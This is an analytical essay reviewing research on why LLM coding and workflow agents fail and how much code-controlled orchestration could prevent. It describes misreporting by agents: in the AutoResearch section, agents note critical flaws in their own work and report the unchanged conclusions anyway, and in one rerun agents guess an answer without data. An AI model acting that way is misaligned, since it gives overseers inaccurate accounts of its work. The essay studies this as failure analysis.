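Zhao and colleagues assign each failed run a single decisive error, which avoids the problem of multiple labels. They studied command-line coding agents, using seven models from 2025 in three harnesses on *Terminal-Bench*, a benchmark that tests the final state of the machine. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for 1,184 failed runs. Two people independently checked every run and settled the labels, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the label.

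The decisive errors fell into three groups. In 57.9% of the failed runs the error was "epistemic", meaning the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. In 32.8% the agent lacked the knowledge or ability for the task, and in 9.4% something in the environment blocked it.

The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise. In one run, the agent had to create a shared folder and tried to use `sudo`, a command that runs another command with administrator rights. The error message showed that `sudo` was not installed, but the agent wrongly concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder in the wrong place. It then set the access rules and checked them carefully. Its steps were in a sensible order throughout, so code that enforced the same order would still have put the folder in the wrong place.

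None of the nine detailed causes exactly matches a wrong control decision. The closest is "premature action", in which the agent acts before making a basic check, at 3.7%. "Specification neglect", at 14.9%, covers requirements that the agent ignored or forgot. Some of these will be skipped steps, such as a test it was told to run, and others will concern content, such as a file's format. In another 4.1% of runs, the agent continued despite evidence against its assumption, and a better controller might have sent it back to investigate. Counting all three in full gives 22.7%, so the share of control-flow failures in these runs is probably between 4% and 23%, depending on how many of the neglected requirements were steps.

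This is much lower than the 36.5% of labels in the Berkeley study, partly because the two studies record different moments in a run. Zhao and colleagues also describe what agents did after the point from which they never recovered. In 15% of failed runs, the agent mainly kept repeating the same approach, and in 18% it gave up almost at once. An annotator using the Berkeley modes could reasonably label these runs as step repetition and premature termination. Zhao and colleagues would instead look for the earlier mistake that led to this behavior, typically at about the seventh step.

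Breaking a loop at this stage would at least save money, since the runs that kept repeating themselves accounted for 29% of all the steps agents took after their failures became final. It might also allow some tasks to succeed, because "final" here means only that the agent did not recover in that run. A program that restarted the task from a clean state might have completed it.

Why a model fails also depends on the harness. Epistemic errors made up 57% to 80% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures across the three harnesses. Across all models and harnesses, the share ranged from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude in Terminus 2. The harnesses differ in more than orchestration, so these figures don't isolate its effect.

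Zhao and colleagues excluded from the count 1,197 of the 5,040 planned runs, which ended abnormally or did not complete, mainly because of infrastructure and harness conditions. They did so because it is impossible to tell from an incomplete log what the agent would have done. That is sensible in a study of agent behaviour, but it makes 9.4% too low an estimate of how often something outside the model goes wrong. Some of the excluded runs may have failed because of the harness's own orchestration.

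### When an agent finds the flaw and reports anyway

A study's categories can also hide control decisions. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out 100 research tasks, from forming a hypothesis to reviewing their own report. They tested eight combinations of model and harness, including recent models such as Claude Opus 4.8, for a total of 800 runs. Another agent, which the team had compared with human annotators (a kappa of 0.75), searched each run's code, logs and report for 45 failure patterns. It found 12,712 instances, about 16 per run.

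Fei and colleagues class 92.1% of these as cognitive, such as unsupported claims or shallow reasoning, and only 7.9% as engineering problems, such as crashes and broken commands. Code may be able to help with more than that 7.9%, because in the most frequent pattern, found in 660 of the 800 runs, the agent found a critical flaw during its own review, wrote it down and then reported the conclusion unchanged. In one run on forecasting the load of a heating and cooling system, the agent noted that its baseline was broken. The repair would have taken one line of code, but the agent didn't make it and opened the abstract with the claim that depended on the baseline.

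Fei and colleagues classify this pattern as a lack of cognitive depth. In terms of control flow, though, the agent judged correctly and then took the wrong branch instead of going back to revise. They point out that the system could refuse the report until either the result or the claim had changed. They did not test such a gate, which would depend on the agent continuing to write down the flaws it finds. The count also does not show how often the agent could have repaired the flaw.

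The same pattern can look common or rare depending on whether we count runs or instances. It occurs in 82.5% of runs but makes up only 5.2% of all instances, because each run contains many other instances.

Fei and colleagues attribute the weakness to the models rather than the harnesses because the same patterns recurred in all eight combinations of the two. Their design gives only limited support for this. Six of the eight combinations used the same harness, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one harness. All three harnesses also leave most decisions about the order of work to the model, so the patterns could come from this shared arrangement rather than from the models.

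### Papers, bug reports and vendors

The failures researchers find depend partly on where they look. Li and colleagues compared 397 failures described in academic papers with 1,196 reported on GitHub. The papers mostly described problems of planning, reasoning and knowledge, while the GitHub reports were mostly about carrying out actions, with many failures of tools, interfaces and infrastructure. Li and colleagues warn that this difference may reflect what people can observe and choose to report, not how often each failure happens. Programmers presumably file bug reports in the hope that someone can fix the problem, and a library's maintainers can repair a broken connection more easily than a model's reasoning.

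When the researchers matched their 65 failure types to the 14 Berkeley modes, 63% of the GitHub cases fell under types with no counterpart. They looked more closely at 50 of the cases and judged that 39 fit none of the modes. The Berkeley percentages therefore leave out many of the problems that engineers meet, and the share for step repetition would shrink if those problems were added to the total.

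The kind of system also matters. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (2025) covers workflows that developers built on orchestration platforms. Failures inside a single agent were the most common, especially gaps in knowledge or reasoning and poor prompts. The platforms caused the fewest. This pattern would make sense if platforms already set much of the order of steps, because the remaining mistakes would mostly concern content. But counting the remaining failures can't show how many the platforms prevented.

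*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) groups the failures reported in 27 papers on 19 benchmarks into six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, security, and problems with the measurements themselves. Control flow has no cluster of its own, so an agent that skips a step might fall under planning, one that loses track after a hundred steps under long tasks, and one that waits for another agent's reply under coordination. The paper can therefore support the claim that control-flow failures recur across many benchmarks, but it does not report what share of all failures they make up. It also found that adding more scaffolding did not consistently make agents more reliable.

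Companies that sell agent software tend to be more confident about the cause. Augment Code's *why multi agent llm systems fail and how to fix them* attributes the failures to "the underlying architecture" and cites the Berkeley study. It combines percentages from the study's intermediate version with the larger number of traces from the current one. It also calls the largest category "specification problems" and describes it as unclear roles and task definitions, although the category also includes step repetition and failure to recognise that a task is complete. The article reports no new runs, so its claim about the cause is an opinion about the Berkeley data.

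## Why removing a type of error does not remove as many failed tasks

An annotator can record that an agent skipped a step. The second premise of the case for code control claims more: that the task would have succeeded if the agent hadn't skipped it. Two fractions keep these questions apart. The labelled share is the fraction of failed runs that annotators assign to a given type of error. The removable share compares failures before and after a change of orchestration alone, so it also has to count any tasks that code breaks. If $F_m$ tasks fail under model-led control and $F_c$ fail under code control, it is

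$$R = \frac{F_m - F_c}{F_m}.$$

If code rescues 20 of 100 failed tasks but breaks five others, 85 tasks fail and $R$ is 15%, not 20%.

Breaking tasks that would have succeeded matters most for agents that already do well. An agent that fails 20% of its tasks has four successes for every failure, so breaking 5% of the successes cancels out fixing 20% of the failures. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports this pattern in experiments where a second model corrected agents mid-run. The corrections raised the success rate by about 1 to 3 percentage points at best where agents usually failed, and lowered it where agents usually succeeded.

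Counting all tasks, including the ones that succeeded, also guards against mistaking luck for improvement. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent frameworks working on web tasks. Rerunning the same system up to three times turned 6.9% of the failures into successes. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed, even with the temperature at zero. In one lucky rerun, the task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. The agents never found the weather data, but they guessed 30% from general historical patterns, and the evaluator accepted the answer.

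Someone who tests a new orchestrator only on the tasks the old one failed will credit it with some passes that were due to chance. If the comparison covers every task, chance gains and losses cancel out on average.

### The same fix with good and bad summaries

Suppose a version of the eight-page job needs 25 control decisions and eight summaries, and succeeds only if all 33 are right. The model makes each control decision correctly with probability 0.99, and all errors are independent. Code then takes over the control decisions, gets them all right and causes no new failures. How many failures this removes depends on how often the summaries are right.

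| | Each summary right with probability 0.995 | Each summary right with probability 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 runs, model in control | 253 | 665 |
| Failures per 1,000 runs, code in control | 39 | 570 |
| Removable share | 84% | 14% |
| Failed runs with a wrong control decision | 88% | 33% |

In both cases, about 222 of the 1,000 model-led runs contain a wrong control decision, and code corrects all of these decisions. After the correction, 213 of the 222 runs succeed when the summaries are good, but only 96 succeed when they are bad, because the rest also contain a wrong summary.

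The last row of the table is the labelled share that an annotator would report after marking every run with a wrong control decision. With good summaries it is close to the removable share, and with bad ones it is more than twice as large. When code makes every control decision correctly, the two are related by

$$R = L \times s,$$

where $L$ is the fraction of failed runs with a wrong control decision and $s$ is the probability that everything else in such a run is right. In the table, $s$ is 0.96 with good summaries and 0.43 with bad ones. The formula doesn't require independent errors, but dependence changes $s$. If hard tasks cause both control errors and step errors, the runs with a wrong control decision will also contain more bad summaries than average, so code will rescue fewer of them.

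The shares of failures removed by different fixes also don't have to add up to 100%. With summaries at 90%, perfect control alone removes 14% of the failures and perfect summaries alone remove 67%. The remaining 19% require both fixes.

*Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) reports a test of perfect control in agents that must react to a changing screen before a deadline. A planner model prepares a tree of possible outcomes, with an action for each, and an observer picks the branch that matches what happens. The researchers replaced the observer with one that always picked the right branch if the tree had it. The agent then succeeded in 22 of 42 trials, exactly those where the tree was valid and included the actual outcome. In ten other trials the tree lacked the outcome, and in the last ten its format was invalid.

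The researchers had predicted that perfect routing would not beat their baseline, because in an earlier session the planner had anticipated only 22% of the outcomes. In the new session, with identical settings, it anticipated 59%, and perfect routing turned a tie into a significant win. So the value of the same control fix depended on how well the planner performed in that session.

### Fewer schema errors, more planning errors

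*Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) counted errors in a working agent before and after a fix. The agent used Qwen3-8B, a model that fits on a single consumer graphics card, with no further training. The benchmark was *AppWorld*, in which an agent writes code to operate nine simulated applications through 457 commands.

The solution was a fixed pipeline with up to three model calls per step. If the history has grown long, the first call shortens it but keeps items such as login tokens unchanged. The second call proposes the next action. The third checks the proposed code against the documentation, without access to the history, so that it can't repeat the agent's earlier mistakes.

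GPT-4o then assigned a main error to each failed task. The counts below cover 168 tasks run with a version of the model compressed to use less memory.

| Main error | Failed tasks before | Failed tasks after |
|---|---|---|
| Login or credentials | 46 | 43 |
| Reasoning or planning | 43 | 54 |
| Wrong parameters (schema error) | 29 | 15 |
| Missing or misnamed command | 13 | 17 |
| All others | 32 | 29 |
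| Total | 163 | 158 |

Schema errors fell by 14, or almost half, but only five more tasks succeeded. The removable share for the whole pipeline was therefore 3%, although schema errors alone had a labelled share of 18%. Even if all five of those tasks had previously failed on a schema error, eliminating the other nine errors would not have led to a success.

McClendon and colleagues explain the rise in planning errors as "unmasking". A run that gets stuck on a malformed command at step 5 never reaches step 15, where its plan would have failed. An annotator who has to name one main error will record the malformed command. If the pipeline repairs the command, the run continues to step 15 and fails there, so the annotator records a planning error instead. Recorded planning errors therefore rise even though the model plans no worse.

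The results by difficulty fit this explanation. With the uncompressed model, the pipeline raised the success rate on the easiest of the three levels from 15.8% to 26.3%, but the agent solved no tasks on the two harder levels with or without it. On those harder tasks, $s$ was close to zero, so correcting parameters could turn hardly any failures into successes.

But some of the shift may come from the labelling, which GPT-4o did and no human checked. McClendon and colleagues describe a typical chain of events in which the agent calls a command without reading its documentation, gets the parameters wrong, tries variations until its context fills up, loses its login token and starts logging in again. GPT-4o could reasonably label that run as a schema error, a credentials problem or a loop. If the pipeline changes which part of the chain takes up most of the log, the label can change while the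 underlying weakness stays the same.

The gain in success is also uncertain. The compressed model's success rate rose from 3.0% (95% confidence interval 1.3–6.8%) to 5.9% (3.3–10.6%), and the uncompressed model's rose from 5.4% (2.8–9.9%) to 8.9% (5.5–14.2%). Five or six extra successes could easily be luck, though the overlapping intervals don't rule out a real improvement, especially since both versions attempted the same tasks.

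McClendon and colleagues also report the same baseline error counts for both versions of the model. The counts add up to 163 failures, which matches the compressed model's total. The uncompressed model solved 5.4% of 168 tasks, so it should have 159 failures. The before-and-after comparison is therefore usable only for the compressed model.

Their baseline may also be unusually weak. They cite another study in which the same model, without added memory, averaged 15.0% over four runs per task, and they attribute the difference to the repeated runs. But repeating runs doesn't raise the average, only the chance of at least one success in four. Something else in the two set-ups must differ, and a weaker starting point could leave more mechanical errors to repair.

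In this agent, reducing one type of error did not lead to an equal drop in failed tasks. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of orchestration, however. The pipeline set a fixed order for the three calls but also changed the prompts and the memory, and the model still chose every action in the applications.

### Correcting the suspected step and continuing the run

To test whether an error was decisive, researchers can correct it, let the run continue from that point and see whether it succeeds. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Magentic-One, a framework in which an orchestrator model plans the work and instructs the other agents. An LLM picked the likely error in each attempt at a task. DoVer then restored the run to that point, rewrote the plan or instruction, and let the agents continue.

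In tests by Ma and colleagues, 17.6% of corrected attempts succeeded on two sets of harder questions, 27.5% on an easier set, and 49.0% on mathematics problems in another framework. Most failed tasks contained several attempts, so the share of tasks with at least one successful repair may be higher. The tests did not include a comparison with plain reruns, so some of the successes may be luck.

Many corrections couldn't work because the agents were unable to carry them out. Depending on the question set, 29% to 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often for this reason. In one run, the orchestrator kept planning and never sent the browsing agent to work. The correction told the browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of an article, where the needed link was. The agent had no tool for doing that, so it scrolled down once and never reached the link. Ma and colleagues then added the missing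 tool and improved the handling of PDF files. After these changes, three tasks that had been inconclusive, including this one, could succeed with corrected instructions.

Ma and colleagues also found that several different corrections could each repair the same failure, which makes it hard to say which error was decisive. When they reviewed 29 tasks from an existing set of labelled failures, they considered the labels uncertain in 14, most often because the agent had made several attempts, each with its own fatal mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measured how closely three experienced annotators agreed before discussing their answers, on a scale interpreted like kappa. Agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent but only 0.64 on the responsible step.

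Luan and colleagues compared targeted repair with a single intervention at a random step. People had assigned each of the 536 failures to one of four categories adapted from the Berkeley failure modes, such as repeating earlier work without progress. A controller looked for the same symptoms during a run, rewound to the suspicious step and told the agent what to correct. This repaired 20.15% of the failures, while the random intervention repaired 3.7%. Targeting made a real difference, but about four in five failures remained, even though every one had a label describing what went wrong.

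In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) finalized their failure labels before looking at any repair, then replayed each failure with one change at a time, such as a stronger model, extra written instructions or a richer harness. For failures in executing an action, the richer harness rescued 33.5%, and the best alternative that kept the same model rescued 18.4%. In 59.7% of the comparisons across all failure types, no single change led to success. Some of those tasks may have needed two changes at once, like the 19% of failures in the worked example, and others may have been beyond any of the changes tested.

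In the spreadsheet tasks, the harness returned error messages to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and allowed up to three retries. The model fixed about two-thirds of the errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of the runs with such a fix ended with a correct workbook, because other cells were still wrong.

### Format errors around a right answer

Removing one type of error can fix nearly all the failures when everything else in a run is right. Jin and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B questions about a supplied passage and accepted only the exact phrase as correct. Under the simplest harness, 96.1% of the model's replies contained the right phrase but failed because the model put it in a full sentence. An 18-word instruction to return only the shortest answer raised the score by 66.2 points. A harness that imposed a standard answer format achieved much of the same improvement without the instruction.

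The same can happen with tool calls. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests that changed the set of tools offered to models, for example by merging several into one. The models often chose suitable actions but called the original tools, so the program rejected the calls. When the program instead worked out which action was intended and carried it out, success rose by up to 69 percentage points.

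Accepting such calls didn't always help. With some models and tool sets, rejecting the call and letting the model try again worked better, by as much as 13 points. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) reduced malformed calls in a very small model, but the model solved no tasks before or after the reduction.

An engineer therefore can't tell from a count of malformed calls how many failed tasks a repair would fix. The engineer can estimate this by correcting the calls by hand in some of the failed runs and seeing how many then succeed. The same check works for skipped steps and early stops.

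### Runs that end normally and still fail

Many repairs to orchestration are meant to make a run end without a crash or timeout and leave a result in the right place. Zhang and colleagues measured this separately from success. Their valid completion rate is the fraction of runs that end normally and deliver something the benchmark can score, whether or not it is correct. Most of their 52,168 runs come from testing each of the four harnesses with four models on four benchmarks, and with three of those models on two more benchmarks that involve images.

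Valid completion and success can come apart completely. *ClawMark* simulates several days of office work and gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for one model, Kimi K2.7, with 400 runs in each harness:

| Harness | Valid completion rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 12.0 |
| Pi CLI | 99% | 11.9 |
| OpenCode | 88% | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53% | 58.7 |

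In Codex CLI, every run ended normally, but none fully completed its task. An operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have rated this the best of the four combinations. In DeepAgents, almost half of the runs ended abnormally, but those runs had often done useful work before stopping and accounted for nearly a third of the harness's score.

Zhang and colleagues looked for an error that might explain the low scores. In some runs, the model's reasoning included a planned action, but its reply contained neither an action nor any text. This happened in 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs and 6.75% of the Codex CLI runs, and never in the other two harnesses. A check in code seems well suited to catching this error, but within each of the two harnesses where it occurred, runs with the error scored less than 1.3 points below runs without it. This suggests that most of the runs with the error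 would have scored badly anyway, though the comparison is observational and nobody tested a repair.

On *VitaBench*, where agents handle requests for deliveries, travel and other services, at least 98% of runs completed validly for each of the 16 combinations of model and harness. Success rates, however, ranged from 23% to 51%. A fix that only made runs end properly would therefore prevent few of the failures on this benchmark.

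The rate of valid completion also can't explain some of the largest differences in tasks solved between harnesses. *LOCA-Bench* requires an agent to work through very long inputs and leave an application in an exact final state. With the model MiniMax M3, 97% of runs in OpenCode and 98% in Codex CLI completed validly, but the model solved 21% of the tasks in OpenCode and 87% in Codex CLI.

### Dividing the blame between model and harness

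MiniMax M3 did much worse in Codex CLI on another benchmark, *SWE-bench-45*, which consists of 45 software repairs that would each take an experienced developer at least an hour. The model solved 31% of them in Codex CLI, 31% in DeepAgents, 52% in Pi CLI and 63% in OpenCode. Codex CLI was narrowly the worst harness for this model on *SWE-bench-45*, although it was the best on *LOCA-Bench* by 63 points over the runner-up.

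The ranking of the models changes with the harness as well. These are the success rates of two models on *SWE-bench-45*:

| Model | Codex CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |

DeepSeek was slightly better than MiniMax M3 at repairing software in Codex CLI, but in OpenCode, MiniMax M3 solved almost twice as many tasks as DeepSeek.

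Replacing Codex CLI with OpenCode removes 46% of MiniMax M3's failures but increases DeepSeek's by 6%. Each figure compares the two harnesses for one model on one set of tasks, so neither measures the share of failures that Codex CLI causes in general. The harnesses also differ in more than orchestration, so we can't treat the 46% as the share that better orchestration alone would remove.

It can be just as hard to divide the blame for a single failure. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* describes a model sending its harness a request to replace a piece of text that occurs in several places in a program. The model's reasoning makes clear which occurrence to replace, but the request contains only the old and new text. If the harness replaces every occurrence, it damages the program.

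The model could have prevented this failure by quoting more of the surrounding lines. The harness could also have prevented it by rejecting the ambiguous request and requiring a longer quotation, as the article recommends. If all of an agent's failures were like this, either a better model or a better harness could remove 100% of them, so there would be no single answer to how much of the damage the model and the harness each caused.

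## Tasks whose procedure can be written down in advance

The third premise requires that someone can write the rule for a control decision in advance. Whether they can depends on the information needed to make the decision.

When a Java program on a server is running out of memory, an experienced engineer first reads the memory statistics. If the area for long-lived data is more than 90% full, the engineer saves a copy of the memory and looks for whatever is filling it. A program can make the same choice with the condition `old_gen_usage > 0.9`, because Java reports how full that area is. But if a support agent should close a ticket once the customer is satisfied, there is no equivalent number to check. Satisfaction has to be judged from the conversation, and an automated system usually relies on the model for that.

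A programmer can still write `if satisfied: close_ticket()`, but the branch is only as reliable as the model's judgment, as in Google's refund process. If the model is right 95% of the time, the code will send about 50 of every 1,000 tickets down the wrong branch. A rule based on a measured value can also fail, for instance if the statistics are out of date or 90% is the wrong threshold for a particular server, but an engineer can check for both problems before relying on the rule.

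Sometimes a developer can replace the judgement with a measurement. If a support page includes the question "Did this solve your problem?", code can branch on the customer's answer. That answer is only a stand-in for satisfaction, though, and the rule must also cover customers who leave without answering.

### Alibaba's Source Code Agent

Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, use the memory problem to introduce the Source Code Agent, a system from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It works in four stages:

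1. Someone who knows the procedure writes it as an ordinary program, called a blueprint. The program contains the order of steps, the conditions, and the points at which to call a model.
2. An engine runs the blueprint in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on computing power and memory. It logs each task and retries recoverable errors a limited number of times.
3. At the marked points, the engine gives the model a bounded job, such as summarising an error log.
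4. Code checks the model's reply before the next step. If the reply fails the check, the blueprint can change the prompt and try again.

The checks in the paper's general description look for an expected format or certain keywords, so a wrong diagnosis in the right format would pass them.

The design is meant to use the model "never to decide the workflow's path", but the sample program gets the user's intent from a model call, and the paper suggests that developers can choose between paths based on the content of a reply. If the model misreads the user's intent, the run could still take the wrong path.

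### TravelPlanner: 96% fewer violations, 21% fewer failures

A 2026 revision of the paper tests the system on *TravelPlanner*, a benchmark in which an agent plans a trip of three, five or seven days using a database of flights, hotels and restaurants. A plan passes only if it satisfies every rule. "Commonsense" rules, such as not repeating a restaurant and not scheduling a meal in the wrong city, are the same for every trip. "Hard constraints", such as a budget or room type, come mostly from the user's request.

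Qiu and colleagues report that the Source Code Agent passed 35.56% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, while ATLAS passed 18.00% with the same model. ATLAS is a multi-agent planner described in *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). The Source Code Agent had 11 constraint violations, compared with 275 for ATLAS. It therefore had 96% fewer violations, but only about 21% fewer failed tasks (64.44% compared with 82.00%).

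The gap exists mainly because the 11 and the 275 count only commonsense violations. Violations of hard constraints rose from 265 to 336, and a plan fails if it breaks even one hard constraint.

The comparison may also use the wrong baseline. Qiu and colleagues say that they ran the benchmark's 1,000 test tasks, but a single run on 1,000 tasks can't produce a pass rate of 35.56%. That figure is exactly 64 out of 180, and the benchmark's validation set has 180 tasks. ATLAS passed 23.33% of the validation set, so if the Source Code Agent ran on the same set, failed tasks fell by about 16%. The results with Claude Sonnet 4 would then compare as follows, in tasks out of 180:

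| System | All commonsense rules met | All hard constraints met | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 41 | 70 | 21 |
| ATLAS | 68 | 70 | 42 |
| ATLAS, told two more rules | 87 | 85 | 60 |
| Source Code Agent | 98 | 70 | 64 |

ReAct is a common model-led loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions. The Source Code Agent met all the hard constraints in the same number of plans as ReAct and the standard version of ATLAS each did. Of its 116 failed plans, 110 broke a hard constraint and six broke only commonsense rules, so perfect enforcement of the commonsense rules would have fixed at most six.

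The count of 11 violations is doubtful, because if 98 of 180 plans met every commonsense rule, the other 82 must each have broken at least one. The pass rates are a safer measure of the improvement.

A programmer can write a commonsense rule once for all trips. To meet a hard constraint, the system has to read the request correctly and then find a combination of flights, rooms and meals that fits the request. Code can easily add up the cost of a finished plan, but if the total is too high, the system still has to find a cheaper plan.

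Code can do that search too if it has all the constraints in a form it can use. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier system that reached 93.9% with GPT-4 by using a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. They object that its developers built in the benchmark's constraints beforehand, whereas a real travel agent would have to discover some of them. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to test whether an agent can find constraints, but the result gives a company that already knows its constraints a good reason to write them down.

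### ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and an unreliable ablation

Qiu and colleagues also tested the design on *ScienceWorld*, which simulates school science experiments in text, and *ALFWorld*, which simulates household chores. All systems used Claude Sonnet 4.

On *ScienceWorld*, the Source Code Agent solved 17 of 30 tasks and ReAct solved 13. It also averaged fewer steps (16.6 versus 22.3). Both systems failed on experiments such as growing plants and working out genetic inheritance, where the right steps depend on what the agent discovers and so can't be fixed in advance. The paper also gives an average success rate of 70.4% over three runs, with a spread of 1.9 points, which is hard to reconcile with 17 out of 30 (56.7%).

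*ALFWorld* suits a blueprint better because its chores follow a few templates, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. The Source Code Agent completed 130 of 134 chores on the first attempt. Reflexion, which has the agent review a failed attempt before trying again, completed 128 with up to three attempts. The fixed procedure mostly saved retries, since Reflexion left only six chores unfinished.

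The original version of the paper used *τ-bench*, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under company rules. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Source Code Agent completed 77.0% of the retail tasks and 56.0% of the airline tasks. The same model choosing its own tool calls completed 69.2% of the retail tasks and 46.0% of the airline tasks. The average failure rate across the two areas was 21% lower with the Source Code Agent.

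Taken at face value, an ablation (a test that adds or removes parts of a system to measure their effects) suggests that most of this gain came from an extra check and very little from the fixed workflow alone. Moving the workflow into code raised the average success rate by only 1.1 points, from 48.2% to 49.3%. Adding a "double check", in which code makes the model compare its proposed action with the rules, raised it by another 11.7 points. Specialised retail tools, which combine several operations into one call, then raised the retail score by three points.

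But the ablation probably mixes models. The paper says every row uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet the first row matches the paper's results for GPT-4o without the framework, and the second matches those for the older Claude 3 Sonnet with it. The coded workflow and the double check together add 3.4 points to the 57.6% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged without the framework, but the ablation can't show how much each contributes.

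### Expert knowledge in the blueprint

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a blueprint supplies knowledge as well as control. Qiu and colleagues say the Source Code Agent takes fewer steps than ReAct on *ScienceWorld* because ReAct has to rediscover the experimental procedure on every run. The Source Code Agent starts with a procedure that a person wrote. A person given the same instructions would also work faster, whether or not they chose each step themselves.

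Choi and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps on *TravelPlanner*. ATLAS normally has a model work out the constraints from the request and the search results. When they told it two of the benchmark's less obvious rules, which forbid repeating a restaurant or combining flights with driving, it passed 60 tasks instead of 42, with no change in how its steps were controlled. If the Source Code Agent ran on the same 180 tasks, its lead over ATLAS shrinks from 22 tasks to four, and its blueprint may well contain both rules.

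Qiu and colleagues cite a controlled ablation on *TravelPlanner* as evidence that their gains come from enforcement by code rather than from a richer specification. Enforcement may well help, since a model can ignore a rule in its prompt. But the improvement in ATLAS shows that specification alone can produce a gain nearly as large as theirs.

ATLAS is also a poor example of model-led control because its program runs a fixed loop. One model proposes a plan, and another returns a verdict of valid, invalid or unsatisfiable. The code then accepts the plan, requests a revision or starts a new search. In one example, the checking model returned "unsatisfiable" for a drive from Pittsburgh to Baltimore because the search results listed only the outward journey, even though another model had already calculated the cost of driving both ways. So the code started a search for flights.

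A fair test would change only whether code or the model chooses the next step. Both versions would use the same model, tasks, written rules, tools, output checks and retry limit. Each model call would also contain the same information as far as possible, which was not the case in the customer-service comparison by Dennis and colleagues.

*Compile, Then Page* (2026) meets the condition about knowledge because both of its agents work from the same machine-readable customer service rules, taken from a benchmark. The benchmark turns the rules into prose for the baseline agent's prompt, and a compiler turns them into a program for the other agent. Neither agent gets extra advice from an expert. The program also tracks the agent's place in the procedure and can show the model only the part it currently needs. When it does, the two agents' prompts again differ in length.

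### Two blueprints in production

Qiu and colleagues report on two blueprints that diagnose software faults and draft tickets for engineers to review. One handles the Java memory problem on tens of thousands of servers, which produce about 40 groups of errors a week. It calls a model twice per incident, once to explain the cause and once to suggest a repair.

Saving a copy of a Java program's memory (a heap dump) freezes the program, so the code blocks heap dumps while the server is handling users' requests. Before this rule, there were about six heap dumps a quarter on busy servers, and afterwards there were none. The rule suits code because the system can check whether a server is receiving traffic.

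The other blueprint sorts about 800 groups of crashes a day from an Android app. False tickets fell from roughly 30% to 8%. If the code can't match a crash to a source file, it passes the crash to a person, and it drafts a ticket only if it finds a suspect code change. Part of the improvement therefore comes from not drafting tickets for some crashes, and the reported outcomes don't include how often that happens.

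Preparing a reviewed draft took about 5 minutes instead of 30 for the memory problem, and 8 minutes instead of four hours for the crashes. But the longer times are for manual work, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of code control from that of automation. Qiu and colleagues describe the figures as operational, not experimental.

They also removed individual checks while keeping the rest of the workflow. With one check removed, the memory workflow reported a leak from empty data, and with another removed, the crash workflow attributed a crash to a file that didn't exist. These trials are closer to a test of orchestration than the before-and-after figures are, although the paper gives no failure rates for them.

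### What written procedures leave out

The two blueprints are short, at 332 lines of code for the memory problem and 290 for the crashes. Qiu and colleagues report that more than 90% of the 53 workflows people wrote with help from AI agents passed within five rounds of discussion. To pass, a blueprint had to run, meet its own conditions on a trial task and satisfy a reviewer, which is a modest standard. Some of the remaining workflows had contradictory business rules, which their owners had to settle before anyone could code them.

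A company's written procedure may not include all the rules, because companies keep such documents short for staff who already know the details. Nakayama, Sota and colleagues (2026), in *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*, tested how well a model could turn eight workplace procedures into automated workflows. When they supplied the missing background knowledge, the rate of functional equivalence, meaning that the automation did the intended job, rose from 12% to 58%, though many gaps remained.

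*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in software operations. Most of the errors and delays arose when an agent translated a vague instruction into an exact database query. The remedy was to turn frequently repeated steps into fixed tools that the agent can call.

Rules also need maintenance. In Nakayama and colleagues' tests, the background knowledge they had already collected covered 79.5% of the new gaps that appeared when a procedure changed, so someone would still have to find the knowledge to fill the rest.

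Some tasks keep requiring new rules. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an agent that reads research papers and proposes improvements to a commercial recommendation system. Engineers first hard-coded the sequence of reading, checking and repair, but new kinds of papers and business systems kept requiring new branches. They eventually let the agent choose what to read and how to revise its proposals, while code still controlled permissions, budgets, output checks and delivery.

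The change brought back some control problems. The agent could keep reading without settling on a proposal, or reopen a broad investigation after a small comment from the reviewer. The engineers responded with a simpler rule that the agent must first submit a complete proposal and then fix only what prevents its approval. They could write this rule in advance even though they couldn't write down the steps of the investigation.

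### How many deployed agents follow a set procedure

Most agents in commercial use seem to do work with a known structure. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. In 16 cases, developers had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, in a sandbox with automated tests.

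One of the 16 agents helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need, and then identifies risks, but it works on its own within each stage. The 16 cases therefore show that teams could write down the main stages, while the model may still control many smaller steps.

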